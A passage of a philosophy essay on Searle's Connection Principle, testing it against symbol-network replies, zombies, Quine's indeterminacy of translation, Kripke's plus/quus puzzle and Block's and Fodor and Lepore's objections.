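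The identity reply doesn't explain that either. Physicists can explain why fast-moving molecules melt butter and make mercury expand, which is a large part of why we believe heat is their motion. Someone who identifies a desire for water with a pattern of neural firing needs a similar explanation of why this pattern is a desire for water. In a reply to Fodor and Lepore that González-Castán quotes, Searle asks what makes it true that nonconscious brain processes have a "level of description" at which they are unconscious mental states. Many cognitive scientists would answer that the brain contains symbols.

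### Two symbols for one liquid

According to the *language of thought* hypothesis, thinking is the manipulation of symbols in the brain, roughly as a computer manipulates strings of characters. These symbols combine into larger ones, as words combine into sentences. To want water is to have the symbol for water in whatever part of the brain sets goals. The symbol for H2O is different, and may well contain the symbol for hydrogen. The woman can have the water symbol among her goals without the H2O symbol, although both stand for the same liquid. Similarly, a host could write "Mark Twain" on a guest list without writing "Samuel Clemens".

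This hypothesis often goes together with a *conceptual role* theory, on which the meaning of a symbol depends at least partly on how a person uses it in reasoning. Someone who thinks a jug contains water will conclude that she can drink it, while someone who thinks it contains H2O will conclude, if she knows the chemistry, that it contains hydrogen. On this view, the difference between the two aspects is a difference between two sets of inferences. The symbols can play these roles without anyone being conscious of them.

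In his 1990 commentary on Searle, Ned Block wrote that cognitive scientists' main reply should be a language of thought theory of aspectual shape, though he pursued a different one himself. Ludwig reports that Georges Rey, another commentator, rejects the step that Searle's example depends on. Rey's references, listed together with Searle's, include Block's *Advertisement for a semantics for psychology* (1986), a defence of conceptual role theory.

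A toy machine with six symbols makes the reply easier to judge. W links to "drink" and "rain", and H links to "hydrogen" and "molecule". When a symbol becomes active, it activates the symbols it links to. The machine also has a goal slot, which keeps any symbol we put in it active, and a wire from "drink" to a motor that opens a tap.

A functional description easily distinguishes the two states. Putting W into the slot activates "drink" and opens the tap, while putting H there activates "hydrogen" and "molecule" and leaves the tap shut.

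But this is too easy, because the two goals lead to different behaviour, and Searle's puzzle concerns people who would behave the same. We can fix this by teaching the machine some chemistry, in the form of a link from H to W. H then activates W, W activates "drink", and the tap opens no matter which goal is in the slot.

The two goals differ inside the machine, though someone who watched only the tap might not notice. When the goal is H, the signal must cross an extra link, so the tap opens slightly later, and "hydrogen" becomes active along the way. If we cut that link, H no longer opens the tap but W still does.

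Clark (1990), in *Aspects and algorithms*, used differences of this kind to argue against Searle, who holds that a functional description describes causes in terms of our own interests. Clark's example is a part of the visual system that works out the shapes of objects from their shading. There are many ways to do this, and they differ in how long they take on various problems and in what goes wrong when they are damaged. Which method the brain uses is therefore a fact about the brain, whatever scientists are interested in, and it doesn't depend on anyone being conscious of the method.

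Clark concedes that Searle may be right about aspects, since the notion of an aspect seems tied to that of a conscious point of view. He thinks the psychology of information processing doesn't need aspects, as long as there are facts about which algorithm the brain uses. This defends the science but leaves open whether the machine wants water *as water*.

The machine also helps explain sleep, because switching it off removes no links and so leaves the difference between W and H in its wiring. Bruce Bridgeman, a psychologist who also commented on Searle's article, suggests that the brain may instead construct the aspect when it retrieves a memory. He points out that the information on his computer's disc has no margins or paragraphs until the computer formats it for the screen. This seems possible, but two documents can appear on the same screen with their paragraphs in different places, so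 something on the disc must differ between them, just as the sleeper's brain differs in some way from his neighbour's.

### What makes a symbol concern hydrogen

So far we have labeled the toy machine's symbols with English words, but the machine itself has only switches and wires. Writing "hydrogen" next to a symbol doesn't explain why the symbol is about hydrogen.

Suppose we erase the words. Without the motor and the extra link, the network is symmetrical, because W and H each lead to two other symbols. We could swap W with H, "drink" with "hydrogen" and "rain" with "molecule", and every link would still be in place. The structure contains two separate symbols, but nothing in it makes W rather than H the symbol for water.

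The motor and the extra link remove the symmetry, since only one of the six symbols now leads to the motor. But we can still reinterpret the whole network at once:

| Place in the network | Reading about water | Reading about salt |
|---|---|---|
| W | water | salt |
| Symbol that W leads to, with a wire to the motor | drink | sprinkle |
| Other symbol that W leads to | rain | sea |
| H | H2O | sodium chloride |
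| One symbol that H leads to | hydrogen | sodium |
| Other symbol that H leads to | molecule | crystal |

The extra link from H to W fits both readings, because H2O is water and sodium chloride is salt. The motor opens a tap, but this doesn't favour the water reading, because the tap is outside the network. A motor that shook a salt cellar could occupy the same place in the structure.

On both readings, W and H represent one substance in two ways, but the structure doesn't determine even that. We could also take W to stand for cats, with links to "stroke" and "mouse", and H for dogs, with links to "bark" and "bone". The machine might have a link from H to W because dogs chase cats.

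A defender of conceptual roles will rightly say that six symbols are far too few. A real person also knows that people can drown in water and that it puts out fires, so the reading about salt would soon break down. But there is a general way to construct alternative readings for networks of any size. It uses a pairing *p* that swaps objects, such as one that swaps hydrogen with Napoleon and leaves everything else alone. A name that used to stand for an object *x* now stands for *p*(*x*), and a predicate that used to apply to *x* now applies to *p*(*x*).

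The symbol "hydrogen" now stands for Napoleon, and the predicate "is the lightest element" now applies to whatever is paired with the lightest element, which is also Napoleon. So "hydrogen is the lightest element" is still true. Every other sentence built from these names and predicates also keeps its truth value, because a predicate now applies to a name's new referent exactly when it used to apply to the old one. Every valid inference is still valid, and no link in the network has changed.

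Nobody would suggest that the woman is trying to avoid a drink with Napoleon in it. One might object that hydrogen is a real kind of stuff, whereas having the lightest element as one's partner is a property nobody would think about outside philosophy. Perhaps people's thoughts are about the more natural things whenever there is a choice. But then the links between her symbols would not alone settle what her symbol stands for, because that would also depend on which things in the world are natural.

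Fodor and Lepore, who oppose the Connection Principle, also deny that a mental state's causal role determines its content, as opposed to whether it is a belief, a doubt or a desire. On their view, the goal slot might help explain why the machine *wants* whatever W stands for, but the links would not explain why W stands for water. Philosophers who agree with them usually look for the answer outside the network, in what causes a person to use a symbol or in what the symbol has the biological function of indicating.

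The reply from internal symbols therefore answers part of Searle's argument. It explains how wanting water can differ from wanting H2O even when the behaviour is the same, and how the difference can persist during sleep. Searle was wrong if he thought only consciousness could produce this difference. But he can still ask what makes either desire about water rather than salt, because inferential roles alone don't explain that.

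## A creature without consciousness, and whether it means anything definite

Searle thinks consciousness supplies what the links between symbols leave out. We can test this by imagining a creature that has the links but no consciousness, which philosophers call a *zombie*. It talks and behaves as we do, drinking when its body is short of water and complaining about the weather, but it has no subjective experience.

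Ned Block raised zombies as an objection to Searle. A zombie has no states that could become conscious, so the Connection Principle implies that it has no beliefs or desires. But a zombie that wants water seems possible, and if it is, the principle is false.

Searle replies that it is impossible. Suppose engineers build a zombie that looks for water. He asks what fact about the zombie would make it true that it is looking for the liquid as water and not as H2O. Programming it to say that it wants water but no H2O won't settle this, for the same reason that asking the thirsty woman didn't. Searle thinks that however complicated the zombie's behaviour is, rival interpretations will always fit everything it says but differ on what it means. If no fact makes one of them correct, its states have no aspectual shape, and he concludes that they are not about anything.

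This last step seems unjustified. No fact settles exactly how many hairs a man must lose to become bald, but some men are bald. Similarly, there might be no fact about whether the zombie wants water as water or as H2O, even though it wants a drink and not a sandwich. Searle (2002), in *Consciousness and Language*, claims only that our own mental states have "a more or less definite content", so he can't require the content of a zombie's states to be perfectly definite.

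It would be harder to maintain that the zombie means anything definite if the rival interpretations were very different and nothing favoured one of them. Searle does not himself argue that this is the case, but relies on the American philosopher W. V. Quine, who had argued for something similar about human beings.

### Rabbits and rabbit stages

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist who has to translate an unknown language without a dictionary or an interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist asks "Gavagai?" on other occasions and finds that the speaker agrees when a rabbit is present and disagrees when there isn't one.

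Quine accepts that this is good evidence for translating the whole one-word sentence as "There's a rabbit". But on that evidence, the word *gavagai* could apply to rabbits, to undetached parts of rabbits, or to *rabbit stages*, which are short slices of a rabbit's life, such as the one-second slice starting at nine o'clock. Whenever a rabbit is in the grass, rabbit parts and a rabbit stage are there too, and anyone who points at one of these also points at the others.

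A question about identity seems to help distinguish rabbits from stages of rabbits. A hutch may hold the same rabbit at nine and at ten, but the stage at nine is different from the stage at ten. Suppose the linguist believes that *blin* means "is the same as". She points into the hutch at nine and again at ten, and asks, "This gavagai blin that gavagai?" The speaker says yes. She concludes that gavagais are rabbits, because two stages an hour apart are not the same stage.

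But she was only guessing about *blin*. A rival linguist translates *gavagai* as "rabbit stage" and *blin* as "is a stage of the same animal as". The two linguists then translate the speaker's sentence as follows:

- "This rabbit is the same as that rabbit."
- "This rabbit stage is a stage of the same animal as that rabbit stage."

Both translations are true if nobody has touched the hutch, and both are false if a child swapped the rabbit for another at half past nine. So the speaker would say yes in the same circumstances on either translation. Asking how many gavagais have been in the hutch that morning won't help, because the rival linguist can also adjust his translation of the number words, so that "one" means that all the stages belong to one animal.

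Quine admits that he can't produce two complete manuals of this sort for a real language, because he would have to do all the work of translation twice. But *Pursuit of Truth* (1990) gives a general method for reinterpreting reference alone, much like the pairing that put Napoleon in the place of hydrogen. A cat's name, "Tabitha", could stand for the whole universe minus the cat, provided we reinterpret all the other words to match.

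Quine holds that no fact makes one translation manual right and the other wrong, even when we include everything the speaker would say in every situation. As *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains, his claim is about what constitutes meaning, not about how hard it is for linguists to discover.

Quine's argument works less well for Searle's own example, water and H2O, than for rabbits. Quine points out that "Indian nickel" and "buffalo nickel" name the same American coins, which have an Indian's head on one side and a buffalo on the other. A novice who saw a trick coin with the head but no buffalo might call it an Indian nickel and deny that it was a buffalo nickel, so he is disposed to use the two names differently. Similarly, a zombie might go on calling the liquid in a lake "water" but stop calling it "H2O" if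 a laboratory reported that it contained no hydrogen. There is therefore at least some difference in how the zombie would use the two words. Searle would have done better to ask whether the zombie wants water or water stages.

### Searle turns the argument round

Searle, in *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person* (1987), objects to Quine's starting point. Quine considers only the stimulation of a speaker's nerve endings and the sounds the speaker is disposed to make in response. Searle agrees that if this is all there is to meaning, no fact determines whether a speaker means rabbits or rabbit stages. But then there would be no difference, even for Searle himself, between meaning one and meaning the other. He thinks there is obviously a difference, because he knows what he means by "rabbit", and he concludes that there is more to meaning than behaviour.

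Searle describes this as a *reductio ad absurdum* of behaviourism, a refutation showing that it leads to an absurd conclusion. *Objections to Quine* (2017), a course handout on the essay, adds that nobody could follow Quine's argument without already understanding that "rabbit" and "rabbit part" differ in meaning, since otherwise the claim that both translations are equally good wouldn't be surprising.

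Searle can use Quine's argument to deny that zombies mean anything definite without accepting Quine's conclusion about people. He writes that Quine "has a theory of meaning appropriate for verbally behaving zombies." We are not zombies, so our words can have the definite meanings that theirs lack.

In *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine agrees that his conclusion follows from behaviourism but denies that it is absurd. He thinks that linguists have to be behaviourists because of how people learn to talk. A child hears what others say and sees what they are looking at, and they correct her when she gets it wrong. If she says the right things whenever someone can check, she has mastered the language, whatever happens in her mind between the checks. Quine infers that one could gather everything there is to linguistic meaning from behaviour in observable circumstances.

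This doesn't clearly follow. A boy can learn to whistle by listening to his sister, who can judge his whistling only by its sound. Neither of them can see his tongue, but it is still in some definite position. A child who learns "rabbit" may likewise have something definite in mind that no adult ever checks. Quine could say that this would be part of her psychology and not part of the word's meaning, and he allows that psychologists need not be behaviourists. But Searle is trying to show that a zombie's *beliefs* lack definite content, and an argument that applies only to public language doesn't show this.

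Searle's confidence about his own case does not establish an exception to Quine's conclusion. Hossein Khani points out in *Quine and First-Person Authority* that Quine applies the conclusion to the home language too. We could translate English into the jungle language with one manual and back into English with the other, and "rabbit" would come back as "rabbit stage". Anyone who insists that our own words have definite meanings is therefore rejecting Quine's conclusion.

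Hossein Khani thinks Quine could still explain why people speak with special authority about what they mean. Following the philosopher P. F. Strawson, he suggests that we learn to say what other people mean by observing them, and to say what we mean without observing anything. Someone who can do both has mastered the word "means". This would explain why Searle can say that he means rabbits without first observing his own behavior. However, it doesn't explain what would make his statement true on one interpretation of "rabbit" and false on the other. A zombie could learn the same practice and say just as confidently that it meant rabbits.

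Even if Searle's reductio succeeds, it shows only that there is more to meaning than behaviour, not that the rest is consciousness. Something in the brain's internal workings, perhaps together with the way we learned the word, might make "rabbit" mean rabbit, and the zombie might have that too. Quine's argument doesn't exclude this, because it leaves out the internal workings. To show that a zombie couldn't have beliefs, Searle needs an argument that *no* physical fact could make a meaning definite.

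### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke came closer to such an argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). His example also raises a problem for people who are sure they know what they mean.

Suppose a woman has done many sums, but never with a number as large as 57. (Everyone has some largest number they have added, and 57 is a simple example.) Someone asks her what 68 plus 57 is, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, *quus*. If *x* and *y* are both less than 57, then *x* quus *y* is *x* + *y*. Otherwise, *x* quus *y* is 5.

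So 20 quus 30 is 50, and 56 quus 56 is 112, but 68 quus 57 is 5. The sceptic agrees that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125. He claims that if she wants to go on using "plus" as she did before, she should answer 5.

Looking back over her past sums doesn't help, because she has never added a pair of numbers for which the two functions differ. She might say she was following a rule that covers new cases. She was taught to add two numbers by counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting them all. But the sceptic can ask what she meant by "count". Perhaps she meant *quount*, which is to count in the usual way unless one of the two original heaps had 57 or more marbles, in which case it is to say "five". If she explains "count" in other words, he can raise the same doubt about those words.

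The obvious reply is that she would have answered 125 if someone had asked her last year. On this view, what she meant depends on her dispositions, which cover many sums she has never done. Kripke has two main objections.

The creature's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. A function that agrees with addition for all the numbers she could manage and gives 5 for the rest fits her dispositions just as well as addition does.

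The other is that she is disposed to make mistakes. Suppose she often forgets to carry, and would answer 115 when asked for 68 plus 57. If she means whatever function gives the answers she is disposed to give, then 115 is the correct answer for her, and she can never add wrongly. But we want to say that she means addition and has made a mistake. Kripke argues that what she means should determine what she *ought* to answer, whereas her dispositions determine only what she *would* answer.

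Philosophers who think that dispositions fix meaning can reply that a finite thing may have a disposition that covers endless cases. A wine glass is fragile, so it would break if struck at any of countless places and moments, even though it can break only once. In *A Theory of Content* (1990), Jerry Fodor defended the practice of idealising. Physicists accept a law about how an ideal gas would behave, though nobody knows everything that would happen if molecules took up no room. Similarly, we might speak of how the woman would answer with unlimited time and memory, without knowing what else would be true of her.

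We risk secretly defining the ideal conditions as those in which she gives the sum. That would assume she means addition, which is what the dispositionalist was trying to explain.

Mistakes are easier to account for if we include her dispositions to correct herself, as Simon Blackburn suggested in *The Individual Strikes Back* (1984). If she says 115 and a friend asks her to check, she will take back her answer when she sees that she forgot to carry the 1. This works for most slips, although some people would make the same mistake however often they checked.

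I think the most convincing answer is based on how she does the sum. She adds 8 and 7, writes 5 and carries 1, and then adds 6, 5 and 1 to get 12. To compute quus, she would also have to check whether either number had reached 57, and nothing in her does that. Her method also has no built-in limit. If the numbers were too long, she would run out of time before finishing, which is different from answering 5. In *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020), Jared Warren defends dispositionalism along these lines, building the general disposition to add out of simpler ones, such as those for adding single digits.

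The method of carrying doesn't by itself settle what the numerals stand for. Suppose that each numeral stands for twice the number we think it does, so that "68" stands for 136, "57" for 114 and "125" for 250. The sum is still true, because 136 plus 114 is 250, and the carrying works as before. We would have to reinterpret counting as well, but that is only the sort of adjustment Quine's rival linguist makes. Still, the carrying gives us a good reason to say that she isn't using quus, and we would have the same reason to say so of a zombie that added in columns.

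### Could anything physical be adding?

The philosopher James Ross thought that no physical mechanism could exclude quus. In *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (1992), he argued roughly as follows:

1. Some thinking is determinate. When a person adds, she is really adding, and not doing something that merely agrees with addition so far.
2. No physical process is determinate in this way, because every physical process fits several incompatible functions.
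3. So such thinking is not a wholly physical process.

A pocket calculator will do only finitely many sums before it wears out, so its results will agree both with addition and with some variant that differs only for sums it never does. Ross thinks that physical facts about what it would have done, such as giving 125 for 68 plus 57, don't single out addition, because they also fit many functions. On his view, a calculator only simulates adding. He finds it unacceptable to say the same of us, because then we would never really draw a valid conclusion either, and anyone who argued for this would have to draw one.

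Ross agrees with Kripke's sceptic that physical facts leave meaning open, but he adds that our own meaning is definite, and concludes that there is more to us than the physical facts. Searle responded to Quine in the same way, but he could not fully accept Ross's conclusion, since he counts conscious thoughts as features of the brain.

The second premise is the weak one. A calculator's printed results fit many functions, but its circuits may not. To compute a variant of addition that changes at 57, a calculator needs a circuit that detects 57, and an engineer could open the case and look for it. Ross could answer that a real circuit only approximates the engineer's diagram, since it will eventually melt or rust. But this seems to show that the calculator adds imperfectly, as people do.

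Robert Pasnau criticised an older argument of this type in *Aquinas and the Content Fallacy* (1998). Thomas Aquinas had argued that the intellect must be immaterial because it grasps universal things, such as what all horses have in common. Pasnau replied that a thought doesn't need to share the features of what it is about. For instance, a teacher can use a wobbly chalk circle to represent a perfect one. If this also applies to thoughts about arithmetic, a messy brain process could be a thought about an exact function.

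Ross might object that the woman is not just thinking *about* addition but carrying it out. That seems a fair distinction, but the example of the chalk circle still shows that we can't infer that whatever grasps a function is exact just because the function is. The example doesn't explain why the woman's thought is about addition and not quus, just as the wobbles in the chalk don't show which shape the teacher has in mind.

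### Whether experience does better

The arguments so far have been that behaviour and machinery can't fix what a mind represents. Searle also needs it to be true that consciousness can. Many philosophers who agree with him on this accept the *phenomenal intentionality theory*, which holds that all intentionality either belongs to phenomenally conscious states or derives from the intentionality of those states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016), many of them argue that no other theory can explain why our thoughts have definite contents.

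Terence Horgan and George Graham gave a version of this argument in 2012. We clearly think about rabbits and not undetached rabbit parts. But according to the argument, a Martian who knew every physical fact about the Earth could not tell which of the two we were thinking about, so something other than the physical facts scientists usually cite must make the difference. Advocates of the argument say that this is experience, because what it is like to think of a rabbit differs from what it is like to think of undetached rabbit parts.

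The physical facts might fix what we are thinking even if the Martian could not deduce it from them, so the example proves less than it seems to. Similarly, in Davidson's formal language, a sentence's spelling can fix whether it is true even if we could not deduce its truth from its spelling.

Philosophers also disagree about whether thoughts have the right sort of experience. Everyone agrees that there is something it is like to see a rabbit. But the sight of a rabbit is also the sight of rabbit parts, and if we leave out mental pictures and inner speech, it is not obvious that thinking about a rabbit feels any different from thinking about rabbit parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the argument requires such a difference for abstract contents, and that even supporters of phenomenal intentionality disagree about whether there is one. Brian Loar and Adam Pautz effectively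 limit phenomenal intentionality to perception and other sensory states.

Pautz also objects to the argument from definite contents. Suppose two people could be physically alike while one means plus and the other means quus. If experience makes the difference, then their experiences must differ even though their brains and surroundings are the same. In that case the physical facts don't fix their experiences, and dualism is true. So anyone with good reasons to think the mind is physical has good reasons to reject the argument.

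A physicalist might agree that experience makes our mental contents definite, but hold that experience is physical. If she is right, some physical facts do make contents definite, so we can't argue against functional theories by claiming that none could. She would then have to find out which physical facts these are, and whether a creature could have them without being conscious.

Pautz has a different account of thoughts that go beyond the senses, on which their content depends on which interpretation of a person would make her most rational, given her experiences. This may well exclude quus, since it would be strange for her addition to break down at 57 for no reason. But a dispositionalist could also say that the best interpretation of the woman is the one on which she adds. Her experiences would affect what there is to interpret, but the standards for a good interpretation, rather than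 the experiences, would exclude quus.

What feature of an experience of adding could rule out quus? When the woman works out 20 plus 30, she may picture the digits or hear herself say "fifty", but someone who meant quus could do the same. She may also have a feeling of understanding when she sees the plus sign. Kripke discusses the suggestion that people have a special feeling, such as a distinctive headache, whenever they think of the sign. He points out that no one could tell from a headache whether to answer 125 or 5 when asked for 68 plus 57.

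Thinking of quus may feel different from thinking of addition because you learned quus as addition with an exception, so you may notice yourself remembering the number 57. A boy who grew up with quus would find it natural. He wouldn't think of 57 while working out 20 quus 30, just as we don't when we add 20 and 30. He might even find *addition* the complicated function, since he would have to define it as a version of quus that doesn't drop to 5. For all anyone can tell by introspection, doing small sums might feel the same to him as it does to us.

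Horgan and Graham could insist that it would not feel the same, because the experience of meaning addition is an experience of addition itself, and nothing further about it explains why. Explanations have to stop somewhere, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case where stopping seems reasonable, since it is hard to conceive of someone having a reddish experience without thereby representing redness. But addition is too unlike redness for this reply to work. Addition has an answer for every pair of numbers, including pairs no one will ever think of, and it is hard to see how a feeling that lasts a second could settle all of them. If a defender says that it simply does, a dispositionalist could say the same about a brain state.

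Searle's argument against the zombie requires consciousness to fix a definite meaning where everything else fails to, but consciousness seems no better than the method of carrying at ruling out quus. It may still have something to do with definite meaning.

### The sleeper has no such experience

Suppose, though, that experience does rule out quus. The man in dreamless sleep still knows how to add, and he seems to mean addition by "plus". But he is no more conscious than the zombie. He has no experience of adding, and no experience of thinking about Denver that could settle whether his belief is about the city or the city's stages.

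Searle would say that the sleeper differs from the zombie because the sleeper's brain can cause conscious thoughts, which have definite meanings. This makes the sleeper's belief depend on a disposition, so Kripke's objections to dispositions also apply to Searle's answer. The sleeper's brain can produce only finitely many conscious thoughts about sums, and it can produce mistaken ones. If a phone call woke him and the caller asked for the capital of Colorado, he might be confused enough to consciously think "Boulder", but we would not conclude that he had believed this while asleep.

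Searle could call the confusion an interfering cause, as he does with repression and brain damage. But we need a way to tell whether a conscious thought expresses what the man believed or results from interference, without assuming that he believed all along that Denver was the capital. Searle could answer as the dispositionalist does, that the man would correct himself after a cup of coffee and that his mistake came from grogginess, not from whatever his geography lesson left in his brain.

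These answers are plausible, but they rely on consciousness no more than the earlier distinction between the Denver thought and the kitchen thought did. The thought "Boulder" would be just as conscious as the thought "Denver", and its meaning just as definite. Experience might explain why each thought means what it does, but not why the Denver thought is the one that expresses his belief.

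## People who can never notice their own desire for water

The sleeping man's belief about Denver will come to mind once he wakes and someone asks him for the capital of Colorado. Searle raises an objection to his own principle by considering people with a desire that never comes to mind.

Suppose that scientists with a brain-o-scope find a configuration of neurons that people have whenever they want water and at no other time. They discover a group of people who go looking for water when they have this configuration, but who can never become conscious of wanting any. Nothing is wrong with these people; their brains are built that way. One of them might walk from his desk to the kitchen, drink a glass of water, and be puzzled when a colleague asks if he was thirsty.

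If these people want water, they have a desire that can't become conscious, and the Connection Principle implies that there are no such desires.

Searle replies that these people's desire is accessible to consciousness in principle. The configuration can cause a conscious desire for water, as it does in the rest of us, which is why the scientists identified it as the desire for water. In this group something blocks that effect, much as glue on the cap keeps bleach in its bottle.

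Searle thinks that the water-seekers are like people with blindsight, except that the water-seekers have no injury. People with blindsight, which the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz studied, have damage to the visual part of the brain and say that they see nothing in some region in front of them. But when an experimenter asks them to guess what is there, they do much better than chance.

The comparison with blindsight may not help him. On a common explanation, the injury destroyed cells that conscious sight requires, and the correct guesses depend on other routes from the eye into the brain. If so, the patients are missing part of the usual cause of visual experience, rather than having all of it but with its effect blocked. Something else guides their guesses, as if the bottle contained a different liquid that also removes stains.

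The water-seekers avoid this problem, because Searle stipulates that they have the same configuration as everyone else. But this requires a very loose reading of "in principle". The configuration will never cause a conscious desire in them, and it counts as accessible only because it causes one in other people.

### The rule for "finger" and "singer"

Block uses this generosity against Searle. He calls the water-seekers the Less Conscious People and imagines another group, the More Conscious People, who are conscious of things we can't be conscious of.

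His example is a rule of pronunciation. Many English speakers pronounce a hard "g" in the middle of "finger" but not in "singer". In Block's version of the rule, a word ending in "nger" has no hard "g" if it comes from a verb ending in "ng", and has one otherwise. "Singer" comes from "sing", but there is no verb "to fing". "Longer" also has the hard "g", because "long" is an adjective.

If you tell speakers of this dialect that "to bling" means to look under tables, and ask what they would call someone who does it, they say "blinger" with a soft "g", so they have not just memorised a list. Block admits that this is only weak evidence that their brains represent the rule. Searle, however, thinks it makes no sense to say that people follow a rule they could never be conscious of, so for him no experiment with invented verbs could support the claim.

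Block's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Some of the More Conscious People speak this dialect, and they are conscious of using the rule.
2. They use the rule exactly when their brains are in a certain state.
3. Those of us who speak the dialect have the same brain state, and those of us who don't speak it lack the state.
4. According to Searle, the Less Conscious People's desire for water is accessible in principle, because they share a brain state with us and we can be conscious of the desire.
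5. By the same reasoning, our use of the rule is accessible in principle, because we share a brain state with the More Conscious People. Something must be blocking it in us.

One could tell the same story about any unconscious rule or inference that a cognitive scientist proposes. All of them would then belong to the shallow unconscious, and the Connection Principle would no longer exclude anything Searle wanted it to.

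Searle could object that More Conscious People don't exist. Less Conscious People don't exist either, but he could say that we do, and that we consciously want water. It would be odd, though, if what Less Conscious People wanted depended on whether we existed. If a plague killed everyone else, they would still walk to the kitchen in the same brain state, and they would hardly have stopped wanting water because nobody left could feel thirsty. Searle might reply that their brain state could still cause a conscious desire in a brain with a different structure. But then Block can say that a speaker's brain state could likewise cause conscious use of the rule in such a brain.

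A better objection is that a blockage differs from a missing part. Neither a car with its handbrake on nor a car without an engine can move, but only the first is being held back. Perhaps we are like the car without an engine, because using Block's rule consciously would require connections that no human brain has ever had.

However, Searle says there is nothing pathological about the water-seekers, and "that is just how their brains are constructed." They may be missing a connection too. If a missing connection counts as a blockage, Block's rule is accessible in principle. If it doesn't, the water-seekers' desire may be inaccessible even in principle, which would restore Searle's counterexample.

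He could avoid this problem by saying that the water-seekers, like the zombie, only behave as if they want water. This is harder to believe of them than of the zombie, because they are conscious people with many ordinary beliefs and desires. They could tell us all about water, but could not report wanting it.

Searle might do better to question the third step. A foreigner who learned the dialect from a textbook could consciously apply Block's rule one word at a time, but her brain would probably be doing something quite different from a native speaker's. Block needs people who use the rule consciously *by means of the same state* that native speakers have, and we don't know whether any brain could do that. Block's argument therefore doesn't show that we follow unconscious rules, but it does show that Searle can't rule them out just by thinking about the concept of a mental state. He would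 also have to know what our brain states could do in brains unlike ours.

### Access and experience

Block's other complaint is that "conscious" may refer either to access or to experience, and that Searle's argument fails to convince on either reading.

He argues that the Connection Principle is implausible if it is about access. Two states could be exactly alike in themselves even though only one could influence reasoning and speech. The other might still affect what the person thought and did in some other way. Calling only one of them mental would be like saying that a letter means something on a desk but nothing in a locked drawer. Searle mocks the idea that unconscious beliefs are like fish, which keep their shape when they swim too deep for us to see. But the comparison is a good one if a belief becomes conscious just by becoming available for speech.

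In his response to the commentaries, Searle denies that there is an access sense of "conscious". He uses "consciousness" to mean the awareness that begins when we wake up and continues until we fall into a dreamless sleep, and he counts dreams as a less intense form of it. Given that definition, Block's question is how Searle knows that there is nothing it is like to use the rule about "singer".

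Block suspects that there could be experience without access. We would not notice or report such experience, because noticing and reporting depend on access. He cites an experiment by James Lackner and Merrill Garrett, who played a different programme into each ear of people wearing headphones and told them to attend to one. Afterwards, the listeners could say very little about the other programme beyond details such as whether the speaker was a man or a woman, but it had influenced how they understood ambiguous sentences in the programme they were attending to. A listener who heard "She waited by the bank" might think of a river if the voice in the other ear was talking about boats.

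So the listeners had apparently understood something they couldn't report. We can't find out by asking them whether understanding it felt like anything.

Block also mentions a driver who arrives at the office and remembers nothing of the trip. Searle replies that such a driver is conscious of the road at the edge of his attention, as most of us are conscious of the shirts on our backs, and that he would crash if he were totally unconscious of the traffic.

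This account of the driver is plausible, but it makes Block's question harder to answer. If experiences at the edge of attention can leave so little trace, perhaps the listeners did experience the other programme, and perhaps speakers have a very faint experience of the rule. The crash is not a reliable test either. While the man drives, his eyes constantly adjust to the movements of his head, and Searle himself thinks the mechanism responsible involves no consciousness.

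This disagreement reflects a more general one about how the mind works. Many cognitive scientists think the mind consists of *modules*, partly independent systems that don't share all their information with each other. Block says that on this view there might be something it is like for one module to be in a state, even though no information about this reaches the modules that control speech. He thinks that Searle, who wants to reform cognitive science, has to show that this doesn't happen.

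Searle can reasonably reply that an aspectual shape has to matter to the person. Experiences in a woman's language module that never reached the rest of her mind would not be part of how things seemed to *her*. But he then needs to explain what makes an experience hers and not just her module's. The natural explanation is that she can think about it, talk about it and act on it, which again appeals to access.

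Suppose, though, that experience and access always go together. Block asks which explains the other. Perhaps a thought is available for speech because there is something it is like to have it, as Searle would presumably say, or perhaps there is something it is like to have it only because it has become available. In the second case, the thought could have had its aspectual shape before anyone was conscious of it, so consciousness need not have given it that shape. Philosophers can't easily settle this by reflecting on their own thoughts, because the thoughts they can reflect on are both conscious and available.

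### Whether the same desire could have been conscious

Block's argument is about a brain state that many people can share, while Fodor and Lepore's is about individual states, such as one water-seeker's desire for water at noon on Tuesday. Philosophers call an individual state a *token* and the kind it belongs to a *type*. If two people want water, there are two tokens of the same type of desire.

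Fodor and Lepore look for a version of the Connection Principle that isn't obviously false but conflicts with what cognitive scientists believe, and such a version is hard to find. For example, the claim that zombies can't have beliefs wouldn't trouble linguists, because the speakers they study are all conscious at least some of the time. Linguists also wouldn't object to the claim that, for every type of unconscious state, some token could be conscious, since they consciously think about grammatical rules when they do their jobs.

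It also matters what "could" means. Fodor and Lepore imagine a pill that lets people introspect everything their minds do when they learn and use a language. Anyone could then find out the rules of English by asking a speaker who had taken the pill, but it is not clear that this would show linguists' theories to be false. A linguist can therefore agree that we might conceivably become conscious of the rules.

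Fodor and Lepore conclude that the principle has to be that the laws of nature would have allowed each individual token of an unconscious intentional state to be conscious itself. They argue against this version in four steps.

The first is that a mental state couldn't have been just any other mental state. If you crave chocolate ice cream, that craving couldn't have been a craving for steak. You might have wanted steak instead, but then you would have had a different craving. Similarly, your doubt that it will rain couldn't have been a belief that it will rain.

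The second is that a state is a doubt or a belief at least partly because of what it can cause. Someone who believes that it will rain is disposed to act as if it will, for instance by taking an umbrella. If a state had all the effects of a firm belief, it would make no sense to call it a doubt.

The third is that a state can have different effects when it is conscious. Searle can hardly deny this, since he repeatedly complains that cognitive scientists neglect consciousness.

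When a state becomes conscious, its effects may change so much that it no longer belongs to the same kind. If no state of the old kind could have been a state of the new kind, then another state has replaced the unconscious one, which never became conscious. Fodor and Lepore need only one such case to refute the principle as they have formulated it.

Their candidate is the word on the tip of one's tongue. Someone trying to remember "sampan", a small Chinese boat, might come up with "sarong" or "junk", since the guesses tend to resemble the missing word in meaning as well as sound. When the brain's representation of the word is below the threshold for consciousness, it produces only near misses like these, and when it is above the threshold, the person can say the word. So perhaps no state of having a word on the tip of one's tongue could have been a state of remembering it.

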